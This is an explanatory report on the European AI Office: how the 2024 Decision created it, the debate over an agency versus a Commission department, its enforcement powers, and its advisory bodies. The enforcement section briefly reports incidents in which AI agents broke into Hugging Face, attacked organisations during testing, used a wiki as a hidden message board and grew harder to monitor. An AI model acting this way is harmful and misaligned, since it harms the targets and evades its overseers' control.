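# The Commission Decision of January 2024 establishing the European AI Office

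## What did the Decision create, and why inside the Commission and not as a separate agency?

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission that helps carry out the EU's law on artificial intelligence and supervises the companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The Commission set it up by a short legal act, the *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (the Decision). The Office sits inside one of the Commission's permanent departments and acts in the Commission's name. It is not an EU agency and has no legal personality. Seven months before the Decision, the European Parliament had asked for an independent body, and lawyers and political scientists still disagree about which arrangement is better.

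### The institutions and the law

The Commission is the EU's executive. New EU laws start as Commission proposals, a power that *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) calls a "monopoly on policy initiative". The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the 27 member states sit, then amend and adopt these proposals. The Commission is led politically by 27 commissioners, and its staff work in departments called directorates-general (DGs). The one for digital policy is DG CNECT (Communications Networks, Content and Technology), which *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) compares to a national ministry.

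Unlike the AI Office, an EU agency such as the European Medicines Agency has its own legal personality, management board and budget, and is normally created by EU legislation.

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans certain practices, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems and requires some systems to be transparent to the people who use them. It has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, typically large language models, which can do many different tasks and which developers can build into many products. For most AI systems, a national market surveillance authority checks whether the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, obeys the law. The Commission checks this for general-purpose models, which is the main reason it has an AI Office.

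### From an advisory board to an enforcement office

The Commission did not plan an AI Office when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021. National authorities were to enforce the law, and a European Artificial Intelligence Board was to advise and assist the Commission. The Commission would chair the Board, whose members would be the heads of the national supervisory authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions. General-purpose models hardly figured in this plan. The law firm K&L Gates, in *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), noted that they were not yet in the public eye in 2021.

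The idea of an office came from Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the two members of Parliament who led its work on the bill. In November 2022 they circulated amendments that replaced the Board with an AI Office. According to Competition Policy International's *MEPs Push For New Office To Enforce The EU’s AI Rulebook*, their Office fell just short of a new EU agency, with legal personality, funding and staff of its own. If national authorities seriously disagreed about which of them should handle a cross-border case, the Office would have had three months to issue a binding decision. Conservative members had earlier resisted an AI agency because of the cost.

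The European Parliament's position, adopted on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, proposed an AI Office with strong independence but weak powers. It would have been an "independent body of the Union" with its seat in Brussels. Each national supervisory authority would have had one vote on the management board, while the Commission and three other EU bodies would have had seats but no votes. An executive director would have run the secretariat and could have taken no instructions from any government. The Office would mostly have issued opinions, coordinated joint investigations and mediated between national authorities, because the power to issue binding decisions in their disputes had been dropped. It would also have monitored the developers of what Parliament called foundation models and held regular talks with them, but it could not have fined them.

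The Commission's, the Council's and Parliament's texts all left enforcement to the member states. Brookings's *Key enforcement issues of the AI Act should lead EU trilogue debate* compared the three in mid-2023 and focused on their difference over whether each country should have one AI authority or several. Parliament did not regard its own Office as a full agency, and wrote in recital 76 that if the Office proved insufficient, the EU should consider creating "an AI agency".

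The plan for an Office inside the Commission appears in the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), a note of 28 November 2023 from Spain, which then held the Council's rotating presidency. The note prepared national governments for the last round of talks with Parliament. The Presidency wrote that national market surveillance worked well for AI systems, but that the new rules for general-purpose models would need "a new more centralised system of oversight and enforcement". It did not explain why, but the likely reason is that one model can end up inside thousands of products in every member state, so 27 authorities would each be examining the same model.

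The Presidency gave one sentence of justification for placing the Office within the Commission, saying it would ensure "the most effective use of resources". The rest of the passage reassured governments that they would keep responsibility for supervising AI systems and that the AI Board, on which they sit, would remain, with more tasks.

Negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023 that placed the AI Office inside the Commission. The agreement kept Parliament's name for the body but little else from its proposal. The Office would take part in real enforcement against the providers of general-purpose models, which Parliament's version could not have done. Days after the Decision, Thomas Mangin of the news service Agence Europe reported in *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions before voting* that several member states wanted the Office's mandate scaled down.

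### The legal form

While the Decision was still a draft, officials had not settled how much autonomy the Office should have. Digital Watch's *European Commission to establish European AI Office for EU AI Act enforcement*, drawing on a leaked copy, described the possibilities as either an office with its own political objectives or an extension of the unit already in charge of the AI Act.

In the final text, the European Commission largely treats the Office as an extension of DG CNECT. Article 1 establishes it as part of DG CNECT's administrative structure. In the recitals, the numbered paragraphs that give the reasons for the Decision, the Commission adds that the Office is subject to DG CNECT's annual management plan (recital 6) and follows the Commission's internal processes (recital 7). In practice, DG CNECT's leadership sets the Office's priorities and allocates its resources each year,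 which Novelli and colleagues count as one of the two main limits on its freedom to act. The other is that the Office must not affect the powers of national authorities and other EU bodies (recital 7).

Despite its full name, the European Artificial Intelligence Office is not a "European Office" as defined in the Financial Regulation, the EU's rulebook for spending its budget. The Commission states this in a footnote to recital 7. A European Office in that sense is an administrative structure that the Commission sets up, alone or with other institutions, for specific tasks that cut across departments. It has its own budget line, with the details in an annex to the Commission's part of the budget. One example is the European Personnel Selection Office, which recruits staff for all the EU institutions. The AI Office therefore has less administrative independence than the EU's recruitment service.

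The Office is often mistaken for an agency. *EU's new AI office 'milestone' in regulation* (Law Society of Ireland, February 2024), reporting a note by lawyers at William Fry, described it as "a new agency within the European Commission". An EU agency is by definition a body outside the Commission.

Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, signed the Decision on 24 January 2024. It appeared in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws, on 14 February and entered into force on 21 February. Parliament and the Council did not complete the AI Act until June, and it entered into force on 1 August, so the Office existed for more than five months without the law it was there to carry out. The European Commission explained in recital 8 that the matter was urgent and that it wanted preparation to start "as soon as possible" after the December agreement. A week after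 the signing, DG CNECT officials presented their plans to national delegates. Their slides, the Council of the EU's *Next steps for the AI Office* (2024), list recruitment and early work on codes of practice, and note that the rules on general-purpose models would apply only twelve months after the Act entered into force.

The text of the AI Act reflects this order of events. The version that national governments endorsed on 2 February 2024 already stated, in what was then Article 55b, that the Commission "has established" the AI Office by a decision. *Article 55b* (2024) reproduces the article with a blank where the Decision's number should go. By then, Parliament and the Council were writing their law around an office the Commission had already set up.

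The Commission could create the Office by itself because it was only organising its own staff. A new agency would have needed legislation, with votes in both Parliament and the Council. The preamble to the Decision cites the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union as a whole, rather than a particular article, as the legal basis. The Commission can also amend the Decision without those votes, and in recital 8 it raised the possibility of a revision once the AI Act had passed. In July 2026, EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, listed the Decision as in force and showed no amendment, so the AI Act is still "the forthcoming Regulation" in the text two years after it entered into force.

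The Commission could assign work to its officials by its own decision, but it could not give itself power over companies. Its powers to demand documents from providers and to fine them had to come from the AI Act.

### "AI Office" means the Commission

The AI Act's definition of the AI Office matters more for the Office's legal position than anything in the Decision. Article 3(47) defines "AI Office" as "the Commission's function" of contributing to the implementation and supervision of the rules on AI, which is an activity rather than an organisation. Under the same provision, references to the AI Office "shall be construed as references to the Commission".

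Any task or power the Act gives the AI Office therefore belongs to the Commission. A provider that wants to challenge a binding measure has to sue the Commission in the EU courts, because the Office is not a separate legal entity. Officials in the Office cannot overrule the commissioners, because they have no independent legal authority. Novelli and colleagues write that the Office "does not issue binding decisions on its own". It prepares them, and the Commission adopts them.

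The amending Regulation changed many parts of the AI Act in July 2026 but left this definition as it was. Article 3(47) has its old wording in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the whole Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The definition matters because the new Regulation reads in places as if the Office were an authority in its own right. Recital 33 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the Office "the same role and responsibility as a market surveillance authority" for certain AI systems. Read together with Article 3(47), this is a grant of power to the Commission.

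The definition also means that none of the Commission's duties under the AI Act would lapse if it repealed the Decision and moved the staff elsewhere. The Commission could not easily do without an Office altogether, though, because Article 64 of the Act requires it to develop the EU's expertise in AI "through the AI Office" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 64*).

### The case for an agency

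Parliament's main concern was independence. The Commission is a political body with many aims, and it negotiates the EU's trade agreements. Most of the largest providers of general-purpose models are American, so commissioners who receive an official's recommendation to fine one of them may be discussing tariffs with Washington in the same week. Governments also see the chosen form as a chance to influence the Office. After the Council endorsed the AI Act in February 2024, France's economy ministry told reporters that it meant to be closely involved in the Office's work because the Office was "a service and not an agency", according to Agence Europe's *AI Act member states give green light to political agreement*. France is home to Mistral AI, one of Europe's few large model developers.

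But the EU treaties forbid commissioners, too, to take instructions from governments, and Parliament's own design would hardly have kept governments out. In its recital 76, the European Parliament wanted the member states to provide "the strategic direction and control" of the Office through a management board of national supervisors. Parliament required these supervisors to be independent, but national governments fund them and usually appoint them. An agency would therefore have exchanged one source of political influence for another. The trade problem remains, though, because commissioners, unlike national AI supervisors, negotiate tariffs. On this point the case for an agency seems to me stronger in substance, whatever its other weaknesses.

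The trade argument is where an agency has a clear advantage.

A second argument for a separate agency is that the Office has conflicting duties. Under the Decision it both investigates AI companies and promotes the use of AI to make Europe more competitive, and officials who spend part of their time promoting an industry may be too lenient with it. But an agency would not have solved this by itself. The independent Office that Parliament proposed was also supposed to increase the uptake of AI. DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology firms, argued for an agency partly because it wanted more promotion, and hoped in *The case for an EU AI Agency* that the new body would help small companies find funding and investment. Separating the two jobs requires changing the mandate, which legislators could do for a department as well as for an agency.

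Parliament wanted an Office with adequate funds and staff, and a management board that would adopt its budget. Inside a department, managers can move posts between teams without outsiders noticing. An agency's budget is easier to see but not secure, because most agencies depend on a yearly contribution that Parliament and the Council vote on. An agency also has to pay for a board, a director and an administration before it can examine any models, which supports the conservative members' complaint about cost.

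### The case for a department

The Commission argued that setting up the Office inside its own services would be faster, and the dates support this. The EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, which is a separate agency, was proposed in July 2021 and started work in mid-2025. The comparison is imperfect, because the AI Act itself would have created Parliament's proposed Office, with no need for a separate law. But that Office could not have existed before August 2024, and it would then have had to assemble a board and appoint a director with only a year left before the rules on general-purpose models applied. DG CNECT already had officials who had worked on the AI Act, and the Commission could reassign them at once. This is probably also what the Spanish Presidency meant by its remark about resources.

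Supporters of the chosen form can also point to the Commission's experience as an enforcer, although DG CNECT itself had less of it in January 2024. The Commission has fined large companies under competition law for decades, and it enforces the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's two main laws on online platforms. But another department handles the competition cases, and the Commission had opened its first formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act, against the social network X, only in December 2023.

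The argument from coherence is stronger. A chatbot inside a search engine can fall under both the AI Act and the platform laws, and it helps if one institution applies them all. The European Parliament and Council relied on this reasoning in 2026, when they gave the Commission supervision of AI systems embedded in very large online platforms and search engines.

The legal argument goes back to *Meroni v High Authority*, a 1958 Court of Justice case about a scrap metal scheme in the European Coal and Steel Community. The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had left outside bodies in Brussels to run the scheme. The Court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers whose use it can review, but not a wide discretion that amounts to making policy. This rule, known as the Meroni doctrine, poses a difficulty for any agency that would make final decisions about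 AI. Deciding whether a model poses a systemic risk, or whether its provider must withdraw it from the market, means weighing uncertain evidence against competing public interests, which looks much like that kind of discretion.

The Meroni doctrine is less of an obstacle than it once was. In United Kingdom v Parliament and Council (2014), the Court upheld the emergency power of the European Securities and Markets Authority, an EU agency, to ban short selling, because the legislators had set detailed conditions for its use. An AI agency with similar powers would probably be lawful if the AI Act tied them to equally precise criteria. Meroni therefore limits how much discretion an AI agency could have, but it does not explain why the EU has no such agency. The Commission did not mention the doctrine in the Decision, nor did the Spanish Presidency when it proposed putting the Office in the Commission.

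After the AI Act, Pavlidis (2025) returned to the question of whether the EU needs a stronger supranational body for AI in *From the AI Act to a European AI Agency*. Novelli and colleagues favour combining a designated DG in the Commission with one or more agencies working at arm's length from it. They think this would be more robust than a department or an agency alone. It would also fit the Meroni doctrine well, because an agency could test models and publish its findings while the Commission kept the binding decisions. The EU already handles medicines this way, with the European Medicines Agency assessing new drugs and the Commission authorising them. A provider or a foreign government could still press the commissioners for leniency, but to grant it the commissioners would have to depart from a published technical opinion. The drawback is that legislating for a new agency takes time,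 a delay the Commission was trying to avoid in January 2024.

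## What are the Office's tasks, and what can it do to providers of general-purpose AI models?

The Decision gives the AI Office many tasks, but the powers over companies come from the AI Act. The powers over providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2026. By early December, the Commission had sent providers formal requests for information and was reportedly preparing investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

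### The tasks in the Decision

Article 3(1) lists most of the Office's enforcement tasks. The Office develops benchmarks and other methods for testing what general-purpose models can do, watches for unforeseen risks and monitors whether providers follow the rules. Where a product also falls under the Digital Services Act or the Digital Markets Act, it coordinates with the officials who enforce those laws. The Office also investigates possible infringements, including by collecting complaints and running evaluations, but the European Commission makes the decisions, with the Office "assisting in the preparation".

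Many of the Office's tasks involve helping others apply the AI Act. The Office helps draft guidelines, secondary legislation and requests for technical standards. It supports national authorities that set up regulatory sandboxes, where firms can test AI systems under supervision, and it acts as secretariat to the AI Board. It must also consult scientists, civil society and AI developers, and run a forum for the open-source community.

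Under Article 2(2), the Office supports the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI and works with startups. Under Article 5, it helps other Commission departments use AI in their own fields. It also promotes the EU's approach to AI abroad, contributes to international cooperation on AI regulation and helps member states carry out international agreements.

One of the Office's supporting tasks, encouraging codes of practice, has become important to enforcement. Providers can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, while Meta has not. The Commission has told providers that it will place more trust in signatories and send non-signatories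 more requests for information, according to Christoph (2026) in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

### Powers over model providers

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust this work to the AI Office. A national authority therefore cannot fine a provider for failing to document its model. Providers must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, although those of some open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents.

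Under Article 91, the Commission can require a provider to hand over documents and information. Officials usually need this power first, because they can hardly judge a provider's safety work without knowing how it trained and tested the model.

Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate the model itself when the documents are not enough to assess compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through an API (an interface that lets other software use the model) or by other technical means, including the source code.

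Under Article 93, the Commission can then request that the provider comply with its obligations, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Although the Act calls these requests, a provider that ignores one can be fined. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. EU competition authorities settle many of their cases in a similar way.

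Article 101 allows fines for providers that acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum therefore applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million. For a provider with a turnover of €200 million, it amounts to 7.5% of turnover. For a provider with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million.

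The same ceiling applies to a provider that refuses to provide information, gives misleading answers or denies access to its model. Christoph gives a lower ceiling for these cases, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but Article 101 contains no such limit. For the provider with a turnover of €10 billion, this error would understate the maximum fine by €200 million. The figure probably comes from Article 99(5), which covers misleading information supplied to national authorities and to the bodies that certify AI systems. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, also lists false answers and refused access among the grounds for an Article 101 fine.

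The Commission adopted detailed procedural rules for these cases on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before its powers began to apply. Patašiūtė, Prakapavičius and Tihomirova, who summarised the rules for the law firm Sorainen, describe two main parts. The first covers evaluations, including technical access to models and the appointment of independent experts. The second covers how the Commission opens and closes an investigation, how a provider can defend itself and see the case file, how the Commission protects confidential information, and how long it has to impose and collect a fine. A provider facing a fine of several hundred million euros will almost certainly go to court, and the Commission could lose the case because of a procedural mistake.

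### New powers over AI systems

Most people use general-purpose AI models only through AI systems built on them, such as chatbots. Before July 2026, the AI Act was less clear about who supervised these systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote Article 75 of the Act to give the AI Office exclusive competence over systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and over systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine.

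The same-company rule has exceptions. National authorities still supervise AI systems related to products covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, and systems used in critical infrastructure or the administration of justice. They also supervise certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions.

Suppose a company develops a general-purpose model and sells its own chatbot based on it, while an unrelated firm uses the model to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The AI Office supervises the model under Article 88 and the chatbot under Article 75. The national market surveillance authority supervises the recruitment tool, because the tool's provider did not develop the model. If the model's developer had also made the recruitment tool, the AI Office would supervise the tool, but the national authority would still supervise any outside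 employer using it. Recruitment tools are high-risk systems, and the main rules for them apply only from 2 December 2027. Until then, the Office mostly enforces transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine, and bans on harmful practices.

Articles 75a to 75d set out how the Office supervises these systems. Officials can enter a company's business premises in the EU, copy its records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive but cannot decide whether it is necessary. Only the Court of Justice can review whether the Office's decision is lawful.

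A company under investigation can offer commitments, which the Office can make binding. The Office can reopen the case if the company breaks them or gave misleading information. Before finding a breach, the Office must send the company its preliminary findings. The fines follow the Act's general scale for AI systems, which reaches 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices.

The Office can also impose periodic penalties, which accumulate daily until the company obeys an order. The daily limit is 5% of average daily income or worldwide annual turnover. If this means 5% of one day's average turnover, a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion could owe up to about €1.4 million a day.

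Inspections and periodic penalties apply only to AI systems. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the AI Act provide for neither in the case of models, so the Office could inspect OpenAI's European premises over ChatGPT but not over the model behind it. The Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act, which would probably allow it to rely on documents from a ChatGPT inspection in a case about the model. A provider would no doubt object if the inspection looked like a pretext. The Office has no right of entry outside the EU, and OpenAI and Anthropic do much of their research in California.

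### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes three reporting channels that the AI Office opened when the new powers took effect. Anyone can use the complaint tool to report the provider of an AI system that the Office supervises, so an ordinary user can complain about a chatbot but not about the model underneath it. A whistleblower tool is for people who work with providers of systems or models. Firms that build systems on someone else's model can report the model's provider through a separate channel.

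The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 26 August Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported. The requests had already gone out by 29 August, the date some reports give. The Commission confirmed the requests at its midday press briefing on 1 September, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

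In some of the requests, officials asked developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Separately, the Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of training data or had ignored informal questions.

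Virkkunen did not name any of the companies. She said some providers had received no request because they were already in close dialogue with the Commission. In May, by contrast, Christoph had suggested sending requests to every signatory of the Code of Practice so that routine checks would reveal gaps early.

The documents were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers. Under Article 75a, a company may decline to answer a simple request about an AI system but risks a fine if its answer is misleading. The procedure for models also appears to escalate in steps. Euractiv reported that a company has a legal duty to answer but risks a fine for silence only after the Commission has sent a second request.

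The Commission meanwhile faced several incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic said that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. Senior Commission officials said in response on 31 July that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about another case in which its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board.

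The Commission took a harder tone on 11 September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, Cornelißen reports. Regnier would not say when OpenAI's incident report had arrived. The date matters because providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents without undue delay.

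By 12 October the Commission was demanding answers from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. A Commission spokesperson later said that the questions concerned the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the changes each company had made to its safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

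Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the companies' replies. It had fined neither company.

In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and both July incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. That argument looks stronger if the models involved were already on sale in the EU, or if their providers had ignored risks that also affected released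 models.

### Dialogue or early enforcement

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with providers a "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue falls short. It reasons that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code of Practice and already give the Office information, and that dialogue helps them improve how they assess and reduce risks. A company may also discuss its weaknesses more openly when it does not expect each answer to be used as evidence against it.

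SaferAI, a research organisation that had joined others in calling for firm enforcement, wanted the Commission to use its powers early and actively. Its policy lead, Chloé Touzet, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". Touzet argued that the Office should concentrate its limited staff on the few providers with the most capable models, and examine dangers such as biological misuse without waiting for a visible accident.

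Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, and called on the Office to use its powers more actively, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the incident under the AI Act, so his objection may be about timing. Still, an office that relies on providers to report incidents will often learn of them late.

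Events since August partly support the critics. The AI Office had been in contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, yet after two widely reported incidents it still had to ask them formally for information. In a November open letter, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others argued that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They wanted the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

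The case for caution is stronger for fines. If the Commission fined a company over the July incidents and the Court of Justice then ruled that the research exemption applied, the ruling would limit what the Office could do in later cases. An evaluation under Article 92 carries less of that risk, at least for a model already on the market, and would let officials check a provider's claims for themselves. The Commission's early record under the Digital Services Act also suggests it need not start with fines. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against several large platforms within the first year without fining any of them, and argues that this was enough to make platforms take the law more seriously.

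## How does the Office work with the AI Board, the scientific panel and the advisory forum?

Under Article 3(2)(g) of the Decision, the Office is responsible for preparing the EU's advisory bodies on AI. Under point (h), it acts as secretariat of the AI Board and gives the scientific panel and the advisory forum administrative support, which includes organising meetings and preparing documents. The Board represents the member states, the panel consists of independent experts, and the forum brings together industry, civil society and academia. None of them can direct the Office, unlike the management board that Parliament wanted in 2023. *Governance*, by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, attributes monitoring and enforcement powers to the Office alone and describes the other three as advisers.

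### The AI Board

Under Article 65 of the AI Act, each member state appoints one representative to the Board for three years, and one of them chairs it. The European Data Protection Supervisor attends as an observer, and the Office attends without a vote. As Novelli and colleagues note, governments must send people with enough expertise and authority at home to contribute. The Board mainly helps the 27 national administrations apply the Act in the same way. It also advises the Commission on secondary legislation, technical standards and regulatory sandboxes.

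The Board's advice does not bind the Commission, but in some cases the Commission must ask for it. The Office must consult the Board before it evaluates a general-purpose model under Article 92. The Act does not require this consultation before the Commission asks a provider to withdraw or recall a model under Article 93, although that is a far more drastic step.

The Board lost some influence in July 2026, when the European Parliament and Council made the Commission responsible for assessing whether a code of practice for general-purpose models is adequate. The Office and the Board had previously made this assessment together. The Commission must now make it "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board". It must therefore consider the opinion seriously and probably explain any departure from it, but the opinion is not binding. Parliament and the Council also gave the Board the new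 task of adopting recommendations on promoting AI literacy.

The Board has met since September 2024 and is the most established of the three bodies. The Irish Presidency of the Council chaired the Board's tenth meeting in Brussels on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026).

### The scientific panel

Under Article 68, the scientific panel's main purpose is to support the enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models. Its members warn the Office about systemic risks, help it develop tests and advise it on which models pose systemic risk. The Commission can also appoint them to evaluate models on its behalf. National market surveillance authorities can ask for the panel's help, but the Office decides whether each request is necessary and proportionate. Member states may have to pay for this help, and since July 2026 the rates have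 been the same as those the Commission pays.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules for the scientific panel. The Commission selects up to 60 experts after a public call, for renewable terms of two years. If suitable candidates apply, it must appoint between one and three nationals of each member state. At least four-fifths of the panel must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Members may not be employees of an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and they must publish a declaration of interests. The panel recommends a chair and vice-chair, whom the Commission appoints.

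The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 members, most of whom work in academia. Every EU member state has at least one national on the panel. Eleven members, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, come from outside the EU, Iceland and Norway. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

The Commission was slow to set up the scientific panel. The rules on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission had opened its call for experts only on 16 June (European Commission, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025). Applications closed on 14 September (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026), and the Commission appointed the members on 1 June 2026, ten months after the rules began to apply. Its announcement of the appointments, *AI Act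 enforcement gets independent expert support* (European Commission, 2026), gives no reason for the delay. The delay left the Office to prepare without the experts who were supposed to advise it, but it did not hold up any enforcement, because the Commission's powers over model providers did not yet apply.

The scientific panel first met shortly before 3 August, when the European Commission reported the meeting. At a special meeting on 9 October, members discussed incidents in which developers had lost control of their models, whether new models can still be monitored, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. Members then contributed questions to the requests for information that the Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. They met in person for the first time on 23 November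 and began planning their work on subjects such as model evaluations, cyber risk and manipulation.

### How a qualified alert works

The panel can also formally warn the Office about a model on its own initiative. Article 90 allows it to issue this warning, called a qualified alert, if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The second ground allows the panel to point out a model whose provider should have extra duties but does not yet have them. The Act presumes that a model meets the conditions if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation if its capabilities or impact are comparable.

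Members of the scientific panel can start preparing an alert on their own initiative. The alert must describe the facts, give reasons and name a contact point for the provider. A majority of all members must support it, so absences and abstentions have the same effect as votes against. A full panel of 60 needs 31 votes. The panel then sends the alert to the Office through a secure interface.

The rapporteur, the panel member leading a task, can ask the Commission to request documents from a provider. At least a third of the panel must agree, which means 20 members out of 60, and the rapporteur must show that the panel cannot do the task without the documents. The Office can refuse but must give reasons, and it regularly reports to the Board on these requests. Because the Commission appoints the rapporteurs, members who prepare an alert on their own initiative may need the Commission's cooperation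 before they can ask for evidence.

Once the Office receives a complete alert, it has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or ask the provider to take measures. If the Office asks the panel for more information, the alert counts as incomplete until the panel responds with it, so the decision can take longer than two weeks. The Office must inform the Board before using any of these powers and consult it before evaluating the model. If the Office goes ahead, the secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise the Commission. The Commission can also respond by designating the model as one with systemic risk.

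The Office may instead close the alert without acting. The European Commission did not require it to give reasons, even to the panel majority that warned about the model, or to inform the Board. This is a weakness in the rules, because the Office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for documents. Under the amended Article 75, it must also respond within four months when a national authority reports a suspected breach involving an AI system the Office supervises, such as a chatbot, and explain any decision not to act.

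The public might not learn of a closed alert either. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, but the rules do not specify whether this includes alerts. The secretariat can also withhold anything that would reveal trade secrets or the EU's strategic interests.

### The advisory forum

The advisory forum gives the Commission and the Board technical advice from people who must apply the AI Act or are affected by it. Under Article 67, the Commission alone appoints the forum's members, not the Commission and the Board together, as Novelli and colleagues write. The Commission must balance commercial and non-commercial interests when it appoints them. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, the cybersecurity agency ENISA and the European standardisation bodies have permanent seats. The forum's opinions are not binding.

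The Commission appointed the forum on 1 June 2026, the same day as the panel and also for two years. It did not explain the timing of either appointment. MLex's *EU appoints expert panels for AI Act enforcement* (2026) reports that the forum has 174 members. The forum held its second meeting on 16 November, in Brussels and online, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. A body this large is probably better at telling the Commission where companies and civil society groups have problems with the Act than at agreeing on solutions.

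### Do these bodies check the Office?

The three bodies mainly assist the Office. The Commission selects the scientific panel's members, appoints its chair and assigns most of its work. The Office runs the panel's secretariat jointly with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and the panel needs the secretariat's agreement to adopt its rules of procedure. The Commission pays members for tasks the Office requests but not for preparing an alert on their own initiative, so they have no financial incentive to warn the Office about something it has overlooked.

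The detailed rules on the scientific panel's independence are mostly about AI companies. The AI Act forbids panel members to take instructions from anyone, including the Commission, but the rules do not clearly separate the panel from the Office. In early November the Commission still listed Alessandro Abate as a panel member, although the Office had already made him its Lead Scientific Adviser.

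The experts may still disagree with the Office. Most have academic careers that do not depend on the Commission, and officials would be embarrassed to dismiss a warning from a majority of the scientists they had chosen. Close cooperation also made the panel's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic useful, because the Office could put them to the companies with legal force.

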